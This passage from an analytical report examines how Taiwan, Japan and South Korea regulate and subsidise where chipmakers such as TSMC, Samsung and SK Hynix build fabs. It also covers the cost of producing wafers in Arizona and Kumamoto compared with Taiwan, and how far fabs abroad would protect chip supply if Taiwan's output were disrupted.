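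Officials will therefore have to choose a counting method by about 2028, when the third fab could be ready. They could make TSMC wait, but they have already changed how they describe the rule several times, and a more generous count would do them less harm than a dispute with Washington. The American import quota would not force the choice by itself, because it depends on how much capacity TSMC builds in the United States, while N-2 restricts which process the company runs there.

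### What Taiwan could enforce

The closest thing to a legal basis for N-2 is Article 22 of the Statute for Industrial Innovation, which the legislature amended in April 2025. In the English text published by Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs, a company needs approval before it invests in certain countries, in certain industries or technologies, or above a certain amount. The ministry can refuse, or attach conditions, on four grounds:

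- the investment affects national security
- it harms Taiwan's economic development
- it affects the government's compliance with international agreements
- the company has broken labour rules and caused a major dispute that it hasn't resolved

If one of these problems appears after the company has invested, the ministry can order corrections and, in serious cases, withdrawal. The article does not mention nodes or generations, but it leaves the list of technologies to ministry regulations, so the government could probably give N-2 legal force without another legislative vote.

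Most of the amendment took effect on 7 May 2025, but the cabinet kept the right to set a later date for Article 22, according to Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026). The ministry must issue the regulations first, according to the law firm Lee and Li. TechSpot expected Article 22 to apply by the end of 2025. When a legislator asked Wu in December 2026 for the legal basis of N-2, he pointed to a consensus with the industry and did not cite the article.

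Before the amendment, Taiwan already required approval for any investment abroad above NT$1.5 billion, or about $46 million, according to the Taipei Times (2025). In *Corporate Double Exposure*, Lee (2025) describes the change as a move from monitoring how much capital leaves the country to judging the risks of each investment.

Taiwan's reviewers look at TSMC's Arizona plans one payment at a time. In July 2026 they approved another $20 billion for the company's American subsidiary. This sixth approval brought the total to $44 billion, according to 中央社's *經部投審司：核准台積電增資美國子公司200億美元建晶圓廠* (2026). That is about 17% of the $265 billion TSMC plans to spend in Arizona. The subsidiary can also pay for construction with loans, American subsidies and its own sales, so it may never need approval for the whole amount. But TSMC will almost certainly have to apply again before it finishes the newer fabs,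 and the government could set conditions then.

The new fines, which Lee and Li put at no more than NT$10 million (about $300,000), would hardly affect TSMC. An order to withdraw would be far more serious, but a Taiwanese government seems very unlikely to make TSMC abandon a working fab in the United States, which Taiwan relies on for weapons.

Taiwan also keeps a list of "national core key technologies" under its National Security Act. The list dates from December 2023 and includes chipmaking at 14 nm and below. According to SemiWiki, it also includes advanced packaging and the design of high-performance AI chips. Someone who steals a trade secret in these fields for a foreign country can go to prison for up to 12 years. Prosecutors brought the first case over chip secrets in August 2025. They accused three people of copying details of TSMC's 2 nm process to help the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo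 Electron win orders. One was a former TSMC engineer who had joined Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary, and the other two still worked at TSMC at the time of the alleged leak. The law can deter such leaks, but it was not written to stop TSMC from transferring its own process to its fab in Phoenix.

The government probably influences TSMC most through informal means. Its National Development Fund owns about 6% of the company and has a seat on the board, and TSMC depends on the state for land, water and electricity. The same industrial statute rewards TSMC for staying by letting large chip companies deduct 25% of their research spending in Taiwan from their tax bills. TSMC also has its own reasons to stay. It introduces each new process next to its researchers and has never started one abroad, whatever the rule was at the time.

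### The opposition's criticism

After TSMC announced its second $100 billion for America in July 2026, Taiwan's economics ministry promised "three priorities": keeping the company's largest capacity, its most advanced technology and the most complete supplier network in Taiwan, according to 中央社's *台積電擴大投資美國 經濟部：確保台灣3個優先* (2026). Within a week Lu Yu-ling, a KMT legislator, asked the economics minister whether TSMC had even applied for approval of the new money. 三立新聞網's *台積電加碼赴美惹「掏空台灣」疑慮！龔明鑫掛「這1」保證* (2026) links the exchange to wider worry about "hollowing out Taiwan".

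Liu Shu-pin of the smaller opposition Taiwan People's Party pressed the government harder in December. She pointed to Arizona's 4 nm production and 3 nm plans, and asked Wu for the rule's legal basis, method of judging technology and system of supervision. She argued that without a law or a penalty, companies could move out if Taiwan became unstable, especially once they had research centres abroad.

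Her criticism of the legal basis is right, and Wu conceded the point. He answered that TSMC would find it hard to develop future processes anywhere else as it does in Taiwan. That is a good reason to expect the company to stay under normal conditions. It doesn't answer Liu's worry that Taiwan's advantages might disappear in a crisis, though a fine would hardly stop a company from fleeing a war either.

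Liu also asked who would staff these fabs. The number of graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics fell from 135,000 in the 2004 academic year to 91,500 in 2023. Wu said that about 5,000 people a year complete chip-related master's degrees or doctorates, and that this is not enough. Cho said that companies building abroad should train local staff rather than expect Taiwan to supply everyone. This shortage may limit TSMC's overseas expansion more than N-2 does, because experienced engineers from Taiwan have to help start each new fab.

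### Japan's payments to TSMC

Japanese companies sold about half of the world's chips in 1988 and about 10% by 2019. By then the most advanced logic process in any Japanese fab was 40 nm, more than a decade old. The government decided it could not rebuild advanced production without foreign help, and in late 2021 it changed the law so it could pay up to half the cost of a new fab.

TSMC's two fabs in Kumamoto were the first large result. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) offered up to ¥476 billion for the first in 2022 and up to ¥732 billion for the second in 2024, a total of about ¥1.2 trillion ($8 billion at the late 2026 exchange rate). That was more than a third of the planned cost, a much larger share than TSMC's American grant covered. With the 35% tax credit, however, American support is now at least as generous.

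In return, a company that takes the money has to:

- keep producing for at least ten years
- increase production when chips are scarce
- continue to invest in the fab
- protect its technology from leaks

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) can demand the subsidy back if a company breaks its commitments. TSMC should have to run the first Kumamoto fab until at least late 2034, ten years after it began production. The conditions do not require TSMC to share its process with Japanese companies or to bring its newest process to Japan. TSMC owns more than 80% of the joint venture that runs the fabs, and its Japanese partners, including Sony and Toyota, hold the rest.

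METI approved the subsidy for TSMC's second Kumamoto fab before TSMC changed the planned process to 3 nm, so demand for AI chips, rather than the terms Japan negotiated, led to the more advanced process. The subsidy still mattered, because without it TSMC probably would not have had a site and a workforce in Kumamoto when that demand arrived.

TSMC is still expanding in Japan. On 4 December 2026 Taiwan's investment reviewers approved TSMC's plan to invest ¥282 billion in another joint venture with Sony, according to 三立新聞網's *快訊／投審會通過 台積合資索尼2820億日圓出海* (2026). Taiwan's government evidently doesn't object to fabs in Japan as such.

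### Rapidus

The Kumamoto fabs give Japan chips and jobs, but TSMC keeps the knowledge of how to develop the next process. Japan is trying to acquire that knowledge through Rapidus, which eight Japanese companies founded in August 2022 with only ¥7.3 billion of their own money. Rapidus develops its 2 nm process with IBM, which designs transistors but no longer runs large fabs, and makes the chips in Chitose, Hokkaido.

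Rapidus depends on the Japanese government far more than TSMC does. By late 2025 the government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion to Rapidus and planned to raise the total to roughly ¥2.9 trillion by the 2027 financial year. The planned total is 2.4 times what it offered TSMC for both Kumamoto fabs. Private investors were slow to fund a company that had no product and few customers.

The Japanese government also asked for more control over Rapidus. It holds a "golden share", a single share that lets it veto important decisions such as a sale to a foreign buyer. It also pays the company in yearly portions, after outside experts have reviewed its technical progress. Yearly payments make it easier for a government to stop funding a failing project than one large grant would, but each new payment also makes it harder to admit failure.

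Rapidus has kept to its early schedule. It started its pilot line in April 2025 and showed working 2 nm transistors that July. It aims to begin volume production between October 2027 and March 2028, about two years after TSMC. In late 2025, it planned to reach around 25,000 wafers a month about a year after volume production begins, or 15% of TSMC's target for 3 nm alone.

A company that can make a working transistor is still far from running a profitable fab, because a large processor contains tens of billions of transistors. Even Samsung and Intel, with decades of experience, struggle to win 2 nm customers from TSMC. Rapidus plans to compete by processing wafers one at a time and delivering small orders quickly. That may appeal to companies too small to get TSMC's attention, and the shortage of leading-edge capacity will help. But Japan is taking a bigger risk on Rapidus than it did in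 Kumamoto, where TSMC brought a process that already worked.

Japan's broader target is for chipmakers in the country to reach ¥15 trillion in sales in 2030, three times the 2020 figure. Meeting it would not show that Japan can again develop leading-edge processes, because sales can also rise when prices rise, as memory prices have.

### South Korea's control over chip technology

South Korea restricts technology transfers abroad through a law on industrial technology, which carries penalties. A company that developed a "national core technology" with state research money needs the industry minister's approval before transferring it abroad. A company that paid for the research itself must notify the ministry, which can forbid the transfer if it would seriously harm national security.

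A second law, in force since August 2022, removed much of the difference between these two cases. It requires approval to export "national strategic technologies", whoever paid to develop them. In chips, these include DRAM at 16 nm and below and flash memory with at least 128 layers, so the memory that Samsung and SK Hynix now sell for AI servers easily meets these thresholds. Since 2025, people who leak core technology abroad have faced fines of up to ₩6.5 billion (nearly $5 million) as well as prison.

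Past decisions suggest that South Korean officials use the approval system to negotiate rather than to keep all production at home. In January 2012 they allowed Samsung to make flash memory in China about a month after it applied. LG Display waited about five months in 2017 for permission to build an OLED plant there, and had to accept conditions that included stricter security and a promise to invest in South Korea next.

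Unlike Taiwan, South Korea does not require companies to keep their overseas fabs a fixed number of generations behind their fabs at home. Officials therefore have more freedom in deciding what to approve, which makes their decisions harder for companies to predict. The lack of a fixed rule matters less because both memory makers have kept most of their advanced production in South Korea anyway.

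South Korea's tax policy encourages its chipmakers to keep building at home. Since early 2025, large companies have been able to deduct 20% of their spending on domestic chip facilities from their tax bills, up from 15%. In August 2026, SK Hynix approved ₩54 trillion, or $39.4 billion, for two domestic fabs, according to ANI's *SK hynix commits $39.42B for AI memory chip fabs* (2026). If all of it qualified, the credit would be worth ₩10.8 trillion. The fab in Yongin will make high-bandwidth memory and other DRAM from June 2029, and the one in Cheongju will make flash memory from December 2028.

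### Samsung in Texas

Samsung's largest American project, in Taylor, Texas, is a foundry for processors, a business in which South Korea has no lead to protect. Samsung announced it in 2021 as a $17 billion fab that would open in 2024, but then slowed the work because few customers had ordered chips. In July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for AI chips from Taylor, and Samsung prepared the fab for its 2 nm process.

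Samsung's delay suggests that neither an American grant nor South Korean approval is enough on its own to get such a project built. By the end of 2024, Samsung had been promised a CHIPS Act grant, but it still waited for a customer. South Korea's government has good reason to welcome the Tesla contract, because Samsung's foundry business has lost money for years and a stronger one would make the company less dependent on memory prices.

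Memory is more sensitive, and South Korean companies have been more cautious about producing it in America. SK Hynix's $3.9 billion plant in Indiana, due in 2028, will package high-bandwidth memory from wafers made in South Korea, so the steps that are hardest to copy will stay there.

### How SK Hynix's New York plan failed

In 2026 SK Hynix considered a plan for its American subsidiary, Solidigm, to spend about $45 billion on two flash memory fabs in Marcy, New York, and perhaps $100 billion over time. The US Commerce Department, rather than the South Korean government, resisted the plan, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026).

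SK Hynix wanted to fill empty space in its flash memory fab in Dalian, China, with American machines, which required export licences. It planned to use the extra revenue to help pay for fabs in New York. Executives from its subsidiary Solidigm met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, seemed eager to get the American fabs. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, maintained that the United States did not want to send more tools to China to expand or upgrade production. SK Hynix also needed the Treasury to waive its limits on investment in China, and the Treasury waited to see what Commerce would do.

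Solidigm dropped the New York site on 4 December. The licences had still not come, as The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reports. A spokesperson for New York's governor blamed the Trump administration for failing to "clear a path" for the investment. Solidigm said only that it was considering locations around the world and had made no decision.

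The missing licences were probably a main cause, because Solidigm had made the American fabs conditional on them. But the business case was also getting worse. Flash memory prices fell in November after a year of increases, and TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027. One of Reuters' sources on the decision named the slowdown as a reason. SK Hynix had also suspended a plan to list Solidigm on an American stock exchange, which could have helped pay for the fabs. SK Hynix cited market volatility, but South Korean authorities had raised concerns about the effect on existing shareholders.

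Seoul thus influenced the project's financing without publicly using its technology law. Even with the American licences, SK Hynix might still have needed South Korean approval to take its newest flash memory to New York. Reviving the plan will be more expensive after 31 December, the deadline for starting construction to qualify for the American tax credit. The 35% credit could have been worth up to $15.75 billion on a $45 billion project.

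Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that Washington risks placing heavy costs on the companies whose investment it wants. The New York case partly supports this argument. SK Hynix has a fab in China and tried to use the promised investment to get better terms for it, whereas a company with no fab there could have taken the same American subsidies without asking for anything in return. If Commerce had agreed to SK Hynix's request, other chipmakers would have had a reason to make similar offers.

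### Where the governments' aims conflict

The three governments have quite different means of influencing where a company builds.

| | Taiwan | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Keep the newest process at home | Regain advanced production | Protect the lead in memory |
| Power to stop a move | Can refuse large foreign investments; N-2 itself has no written legal basis | None over TSMC; veto over major decisions at Rapidus | Can refuse exports of advanced chip technology |
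| Main financial support | 25% tax credit for research | Grants for TSMC and Rapidus; shares in Rapidus | 20% tax credit for large companies' fabs |
| Treatment of recent projects | Approved $20 billion more for Arizona and a new venture in Japan | Subsidised a fab that will now make 3 nm chips | No public objection to Samsung's 2 nm plans in Texas |

Taiwan and South Korea could both block an advanced fab abroad, but each depends on American protection and sells a large share of its chips to American companies. A formal refusal would put both at risk, and neither government has publicly refused a major fab in the United States. They are more likely to delay a project or attach conditions, as South Korea did with LG Display. Their legal powers are best understood as a way to bargain over which technology leaves and when.

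Taiwan's aims conflict most directly with Washington's. The Trump administration wants TSMC's newest chips made in America, while Taiwan's N-2 rule would keep them in Taiwan for several years, partly because many Taiwanese regard their chip industry as protection against an attack. The conflict with Japan is milder. Taiwan accepts Japanese fabs that run older processes, but a successful Rapidus would compete with TSMC for 2 nm customers, and the two countries' fabs already compete for engineers.

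South Korea's disagreement with Washington is about tariffs and licences more than technology. After Lutnick spoke of a "targeted" chip tariff in September, the presidential office said no details were final and that it would work to protect South Korean companies, according to The Korea Times' *Cheong Wa Dae says no details finalized after Lutnick's remarks* (2026). A tariff that exempts companies with American fabs would push SK Hynix to make memory wafers in the United States, and this is the production Seoul most wants to keep at home.

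Japan is also helping one of South Korea's competitors. In September 2025 METI offered the American memory maker Micron up to about ¥500 billion toward expanding its Hiroshima plant, where it plans to make high-bandwidth memory. This suits Washington because Japan would help pay for an American company's new capacity, but it also means that one of Seoul's partners in export controls is paying to reduce the world's dependence on South Korean memory.

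## What it costs to build outside Taiwan

Estimates of the cost of making chips in the United States range from less than 10% more than in Taiwan to five times as much. They differ mainly because they measure different things: the cost of building the fab, the cost of making a wafer in it, the price TSMC charges for the wafer, or the effect of the overseas fabs on TSMC's profit margin. In public debate, people often quote a construction figure as if it were the price of a chip.

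### The building

In January 2023, TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told analysts that constructing a fab could cost four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan. He attributed the difference to labour, permits, safety rules, inflation and the company's inexperience in the country. His estimate covered the building and its power, air and water systems, but not the chipmaking machines. The multiple has probably fallen since, because TSMC now has contractors in Phoenix who have built a fab before.

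Machines cost more than the building, making up 62% of the $22.6 billion budget in TSMC's application for a Texas plant. Their share should be higher in Taiwan, where buildings are cheaper. A lithography machine costs about the same wherever ASML delivers it. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the company's July 2026 call that it was now paying inflated prices for tools. Those prices also raise the cost of building a fab in Taiwan.

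### The wafer

The best-known early estimate of wafer costs came from TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, who said in April 2022 that making a chip in the United States cost 50% more than making the same chip in Taiwan. He based this on about 25 years of experience with a small TSMC plant in Camas, Washington. A year later he suggested that the American cost might be double the Taiwanese cost. In 2020, Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' lobby, had estimated that building a fab and running it for ten years cost about 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan. They attributed 40% to 70% of the American disadvantage to other governments' larger subsidies, and the United States has since closed much of that subsidy gap.

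In March 2025, TechInsights used its model of fab costs to estimate that processing a wafer in Arizona costs TSMC less than 10% more than in Taiwan. This estimate has largely replaced the earlier figures. In the model, equipment makes up well over two-thirds of the cost of a wafer and labour less than 2%, because advanced fabs are so automated. TechInsights didn't have TSMC's accounts, but it modelled an advanced fab, whereas the real accounts Chang used came from an old and small plant.

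An example shows how a much more expensive building can have so little effect. Suppose TSMC builds the same fab in both places, with $8 billion of machines and room to make 20,000 wafers a month. The building costs $1 billion in Taiwan and $4 billion in Arizona. Accountants spread the cost of an asset over the years it is used, which is called depreciation:

depreciation per wafer = cost of the asset / (years of use × wafers per year)

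The machines last five years, the building lasts 20, and both fabs run at full capacity, or 240,000 wafers a year. Labour costs twice as much in Arizona, and materials, power and maintenance cost 10% more. (All these numbers are invented, but the shares are close to those in TechInsights' model.)

| Cost per wafer | Taiwan | Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | $6,670 | $6,670 |
| Building | $210 | $830 |
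| Labour | $200 | $400 |
| Materials, power and maintenance | $2,400 | $2,640 |
| Total | $9,480 | $10,540 |

The Arizona building costs four times as much, the whole fab costs a third more, and the wafer costs 11% more.

The result is generous because depreciation leaves out the return that investors expect on their money. A return of 8% a year on the full cost of each fab would add $3,000 to the cost of a Taiwanese wafer and $4,000 to that of an American one, widening the gap to 17%. Subsidies would narrow it. If all the spending qualified, the 35% American tax credit would return $4.2 billion, more than the extra $3 billion for the building.

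Utilisation, the share of its capacity that a fab uses, matters more than either. If the Arizona fab ran at 70% of capacity and kept all its staff, each wafer would cost about $13,900, or 47% more than one from a full Taiwanese fab. Weak demand alone could therefore produce a gap close to Chang's figure.

TSMC can adjust production more easily in Taiwan because it has many fabs there. It is converting 5 nm machines in Taiwan to make 3 nm chips, and it shifts work between its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines when demand changes. It can do much less of this in Arizona, where it has one fab in operation. For now the difference hardly matters, because demand for advanced chips exceeds TSMC's total capacity.

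### The price

The price of a wafer depends on how much TSMC can charge as well as on the cost of making it. Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona fab cost AMD between 5% and 20% more than the same chips from Taiwan. Two years earlier, the trade newspaper DigiTimes had reported premiums of up to 30% for Arizona and 10% to 15% for Japan. Su's range is better evidence because AMD is a customer and she spoke on the record, but it is wide, and AMD may have negotiated better terms than a smaller company could.

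TSMC doesn't publish a premium. Wei said in October 2026 that wafer prices vary by production site and technology, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*.

Even a 20% premium would add little to the price of an AI accelerator. Suppose a wafer costs Nvidia $20,000 and yields enough good silicon for 25 Blackwell accelerators, each of which needs two very large pieces. The silicon then costs $800 per accelerator, and the premium adds $160. Nvidia's chief executive put the price of a Blackwell accelerator at $30,000 to $40,000 in 2024, so the increase is around half a percent. The percentage increase would be larger for a cheap phone processor, because the wafer makes up more of its price.

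Buyers of Taiwanese chips may also help pay for the overseas fabs. TSMC plans to raise prices by up to 10% in 2027, partly to cover the rising cost of building fabs abroad, according to a Nikkei report cited in TechNews' *傳台積電 2027 年調漲晶圓代工價格！先進、成熟製程最高漲 10%* (2026). The other reasons given are more expensive materials and equipment, and the report doesn't show how much each of the three contributes. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*, describes a basic increase of 5% to 10% on advanced nodes. Customers who want more capacity for data-centre chips than they originally ordered would pay another 10% to 15%, which could be about as much as the premium for chips made in the United States.

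TSMC could probably charge even more. Wei told analysts in July that he was jealous of a memory maker's 86% gross margin but would not suddenly raise prices fourfold or fivefold, because his customers could not survive it. In June, Huang had also ruled out increases of that size (Constantin, 2026, *TSMC does not rule out price rises*).

### TSMC's margin

TSMC's new overseas fabs lower its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. The company calls this dilution and regularly tells investors how large it expects it to be. In early 2025 it expected 2 to 3 percentage points for the year. By October it had cut the estimate to between 1 and 2, according to Taiwan News. It now expects almost 2 points for 2026, and 3 to 4 points over the next several years as more American fabs start up, according to 张.

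TSMC's results and forecasts for 2026 imply revenue of about $176 billion, so 2 points of gross margin come to $3.5 billion. TSMC can easily afford that. Its gross margin was 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025, according to TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), and 66.4% a year later, even though overseas production had grown. Introducing 2 nm chips in Taiwan currently lowers the margin more than overseas production does. TSMC expected it to take 3 to 4 points off the margin in the second half of 2026, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the third quarter's fall in margin from the previous quarter to it.

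The dilution also makes it possible to check the claim that an Arizona wafer costs less than 10% more. If s is the new overseas fabs' share of revenue, then

dilution = s × (margin elsewhere − margin of the new overseas fabs)

TSMC doesn't publish the share of its revenue that comes from overseas wafers, but 10% is probably too high. Suppose it is 10% anyway, and that the gross margin in Taiwan is 68%, so production costs take $32 of every $100 in sales. If overseas wafers cost 10% more to make and sold at the same price, their production would take about $35 of every $100, and they would lower TSMC's overall margin by only 0.3 percentage points. To lower it by 2 points, overseas production would have to take $52 of every $100, over 60% more than in Taiwan. If the overseas share were smaller, or overseas wafers sold at higher prices, the cost gap would have to be even larger.

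The overseas fabs are therefore currently much more expensive to run than TechInsights' figure suggests. The two findings are compatible, because TechInsights estimates the cost of processing a wafer, while the dilution also reflects training, test wafers and half-used machines, and includes Japan as well as Arizona. These start-up costs should shrink at each fab as its output grows. But TSMC plans to open one American fab after another into the 2030s, so it may be paying start-up costs somewhere in Arizona for most of that time.

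The Arizona subsidiary's accounts look better. It lost NT$14.3 billion (about $440 million) in 2024, when it had barely begun production. In 2025 it earned NT$0.5 billion in the first quarter and NT$4.2 billion in the second, but only NT$41 million in the third, perhaps because of spending on the second fab. By July 2026 the first fab was increasing its output and contributing to profits, according to Chen.

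At TSMC's prices, a fab can make money even with costs far above Taiwan's, so the Arizona subsidiary's profit doesn't show that its costs match those in Taiwan. The profit also depends on American subsidies and on the prices at which the subsidiary trades with its parent company, and most of the research behind its process takes place in Hsinchu. The profit does show that TSMC can run an American fab without losing money, which many people doubted in 2022.

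### Time, permits and workers

A fab earns nothing until it starts production. In *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), John VerWey of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared about 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. The average time from the start of construction to production was 584 days in Japan, 654 in Taiwan and 736 in the United States. The American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s.

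TSMC's first Arizona fab took nearly 1,300 days to build, and its first Kumamoto fab took about 970, from April 2022 to December 2024. Both times are well above their countries' averages, probably in part because modern fabs are larger and more complicated than those of the 1990s.

Permits explain part of the American delay. Wei said in early 2025 that every step in Arizona needed a permit and the process took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. Where no rules existed for a plant of this kind, TSMC paid experts to help write them, which produced 18,000 rules and cost $35 million. That sum is trivial for a $12 billion fab, but a year's delay would mean 240,000 fewer wafers from the fab in the example. In October 2024 Congress exempted many subsidised chip projects from federal environmental review, but states and cities issue many of the other permits.

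Skilled workers were also scarce. TSMC brought about half of its skilled construction workers from Texas, according to Wei, and had to pay for their moves and housing. It also flew in technicians from Taiwan to install machines, which led to a dispute with Arizona's building unions that the two sides settled in December 2023. Labour may be less than 2% of the cost of a wafer, but a shortage of skilled workers can still leave billions of dollars of machines idle.

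TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said chemicals cost five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan, so TSMC found it cheaper to ship sulphuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and truck it to Phoenix. These costs should fall as suppliers open plants in Arizona.

Kumamoto had fewer of these problems because chip suppliers and experienced builders were already nearby and crews worked around the clock. Its first fab was planned to cost $8.6 billion and make 55,000 wafers a month, or about $156,000 per wafer of monthly capacity. Arizona's original $12 billion plan works out to $600,000. Most of that difference comes from the technology, not the country, since Arizona makes 4 nm chips with EUV machines and Kumamoto makes much older kinds without them. Comparing the second fab at each site will be fairer, since both will make 3 nm chips.

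Kumamoto's weakness is demand. If customers don't fill a fab, its wafers can be expensive even if the fab was cheap to build. The Japanese venture lost about NT$4.4 billion in 2024, mostly before it began production. TSMC said on its July 2026 call that demand for older chips was not that strong outside a few areas. Image sensors are one of those areas, and TSMC is adding capacity for them in the first Kumamoto fab.

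Accelerators made in Arizona take longer and cost more to finish as long as they need to go to Taiwan for packaging. Finished wafers are light and valuable, so air freight adds little to their cost, and the main problem is the delay while they wait in a queue. Wei said in July that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. Packaging in Arizona will shorten the trip, but automation may save less in packaging than in wafer production. Packaging equipment is less expensive, so wages and buildings are likely to make up more of the total cost.

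### If every region made all its own chips

The largest cost estimates are for a plan that no government has adopted, in which each major region would meet all its own demand for chips. In *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that this would require $0.9 trillion to $1.2 trillion of initial investment, add $45 billion to $125 billion a year in running costs, and raise chip prices by 35% to 65%.

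The study used 2019 demand and assumed that every region would duplicate the whole supply chain, from design software to packaging, so that the United States would need its own equivalent of ASML and Europe its own equivalent of SK Hynix. People sometimes cite it to predict how a few fabs in Arizona or Kumamoto will affect prices, but it can't support such a prediction. Its sponsor wanted subsidies for American fabs and continued access to foreign suppliers and customers for its members, so an estimate that made full separation look ruinous served its interests.

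The study's investment figures are now out of date because AI has increased demand far beyond its 2019 level and tools have become more expensive. The study put the American share at $350 billion to $420 billion, and TSMC alone now plans to spend $265 billion in Arizona. Even after that spending, the United States would still depend on Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory.

At TSMC's 2026 revenue, a dilution of 3 to 4 points from the partial move now under way would cost the company $5 billion to $7 billion a year. Taxpayers also pay through subsidies, and customers through higher prices. Even with these included, the annual cost is probably well below the study's range for moving all of TSMC's production.

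## Supply security and Taiwan's own security

A government that pays extra for a fab outside Taiwan hopes to have chips if Taiwan can't supply them. Many people in Taiwan fear that the same fab makes them less safe, because countries that can get chips elsewhere have less reason to protect the island.

The case for fabs abroad, or insurance argument, has four premises:

1. Taiwan's chip production could stop for months or longer.
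2. Fabs in other countries could keep running without Taiwan.
3. Those fabs could make enough of the chips that matter.
4. The protection is worth its price.

The Taiwanese worry, or shield argument, has three:

1. Taiwan's chips make China less likely to attack, or the United States more likely to help if it does.
2. Moving production abroad weakens that effect.
3. War therefore becomes likelier.

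Both arguments could be right. A fab in Arizona might help American companies through a war and also make that war slightly more likely.

### Four ways to lose Taiwan's chips

Earthquakes are the most frequent threat, but they usually disrupt production only briefly. On 3 April 2024 a magnitude 7.2 earthquake, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, struck the east coast. TSMC had more than 70% of its machines working again within ten hours and put its loss at about NT$3 billion ($90 million). A weaker earthquake nearer to its Tainan fabs in January 2025 cost it NT$5.3 billion. TSMC's main sites in Taiwan are up to about 200 km apart, so a single earthquake is unlikely to stop them all. Earthquakes can also stop fabs abroad. Two in Kumamoto in April 2016 stopped wafer production at Sony's image sensor plant for more than a month.

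An energy shortage could last longer. Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy, generates nearly half its electricity from gas, and stores only about 11 days' supply of gas. TSMC alone uses close to a tenth of the island's power. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, recently said the company was building abroad because Taiwan is short of electricity, according to NOWnews' *張忠謀不認為台積電是矽盾！* (2026). "This is a small island. Resources are limited," a TSMC representative told Ruwitch (2025) of the American broadcaster NPR. In a shortage, the government would probably cut off other users before TSMC. During the 2021 drought, it stopped irrigating much of the island's farmland while the fabs kept running.

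China could also deliberately cause an energy shortage by stopping the gas tankers. Bloomberg Economics (2026), which models five possible futures for the Taiwan Strait, describes a blockade that might begin as a customs inspection of ships bound for the island. If chips couldn't leave Taiwan, or materials couldn't get in, the world's chip stocks would run down within weeks. Idle fabs could need months to restart exports. Bloomberg Economics considers a full blockade unlikely because it could escalate into war without giving China control of Taiwan.

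An invasion of Taiwan could stop chip production there for years. Even if no missile hit a fab, the fighting could cut its power and data cables, and its engineers might refuse to work. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in a 2021 study that other countries would need at least three years and $350 billion to replace Taiwan's foundries.

The table shows what TSMC's two main overseas sites could do if one of these events happened now.

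| Event | Loss in Taiwan | Arizona | Kumamoto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | Days or weeks of output at the nearest fabs | Keeps making 4 nm wafers, which may have to wait for packaging | Keeps making 12 nm and older chips |
| Energy shortage | Part of the output, for weeks or months | Same, with longer waits for packaging | Same |
| Blockade | Nearly all exports | Makes 4 nm wafers while supplies last, but can't send them to Taiwan for packaging | Makes older chips while supplies last |
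| Invasion | All output, perhaps for years | As in a blockade, with no newer process to follow | Same, but close enough to the fighting to lose shipping or power |

The first premise is therefore true, but how strongly it supports building fabs abroad depends on what disrupts supply. After an earthquake, a few months' stock of chips would help almost as much as a fab abroad and would cost less. Blockade and invasion are the cases that could justify a fab.

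### What the fabs abroad would lack

In a long blockade, TSMC's Arizona site would first lose help from Taiwan. In 2024, about half of the site's roughly 2,200 employees had come from there. They would still be in Phoenix, but they couldn't call in specialists from Hsinchu when something went wrong. The site has made 4 nm chips for two years, so its engineers could probably keep production going for some time. Starting a new process would be much harder, and a blockade in 2027 would come just as the second fab was starting 3 nm production.

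Parts and chemicals are a less visible weakness. TSMC has shipped sulphuric acid from Taiwan to Phoenix, and some chemicals, such as photoresist, keep for only a few months. Suppliers are following TSMC to the United States slowly. About a quarter of the Taiwanese members of SEMI, the industry's trade association, plan new operations there, the Taipei Times reported in March 2026. The small firms among them need help to move, and Taiwan is raising $4 billion for an industrial park in Texas that would house them, according to *Taiwan raising $4 billion to build industrial park in Texas* (Tom's Hardware).

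The worst gap for AI is in packaging, which TSMC doesn't yet do in the United States. Its first Arizona fab could in principle make enough processor silicon to keep accelerator production going. TSMC planned the fab for 20,000 wafers a month. At 25 Blackwell accelerators per wafer, the number assumed earlier to compare prices, that is enough for 6 million accelerators a year, about as many as Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. Apple and other customers would have to give up their share of the fab, and Nvidia would have to keep making an older design.

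Intel in New Mexico and Amkor in South Korea do some advanced packaging, but neither could quickly replace TSMC's volume, and engineers would have to adapt and test a product designed for TSMC's method. The accelerators would still need Korean memory. Amkor's planned Arizona plant may therefore improve American supply security more than another wafer fab would.

The newest phone and computer processors use 3 nm and 2 nm processes that TSMC runs only in Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics estimates that Apple could lose more than 90% of its iPhone sales if Taiwanese chips became unavailable. Carmakers would benefit sooner from fabs outside Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics estimates that the same disruption would put up to 1.9 million German cars at risk in 2026 but only about 1 million in 2030, as chip production grows in the United States and Europe.

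So the second premise holds for months rather than years. The third holds for many car chips and, once packaging arrives, perhaps for AI accelerators, but not for chips for the newest phones.

### What a cutoff would cost

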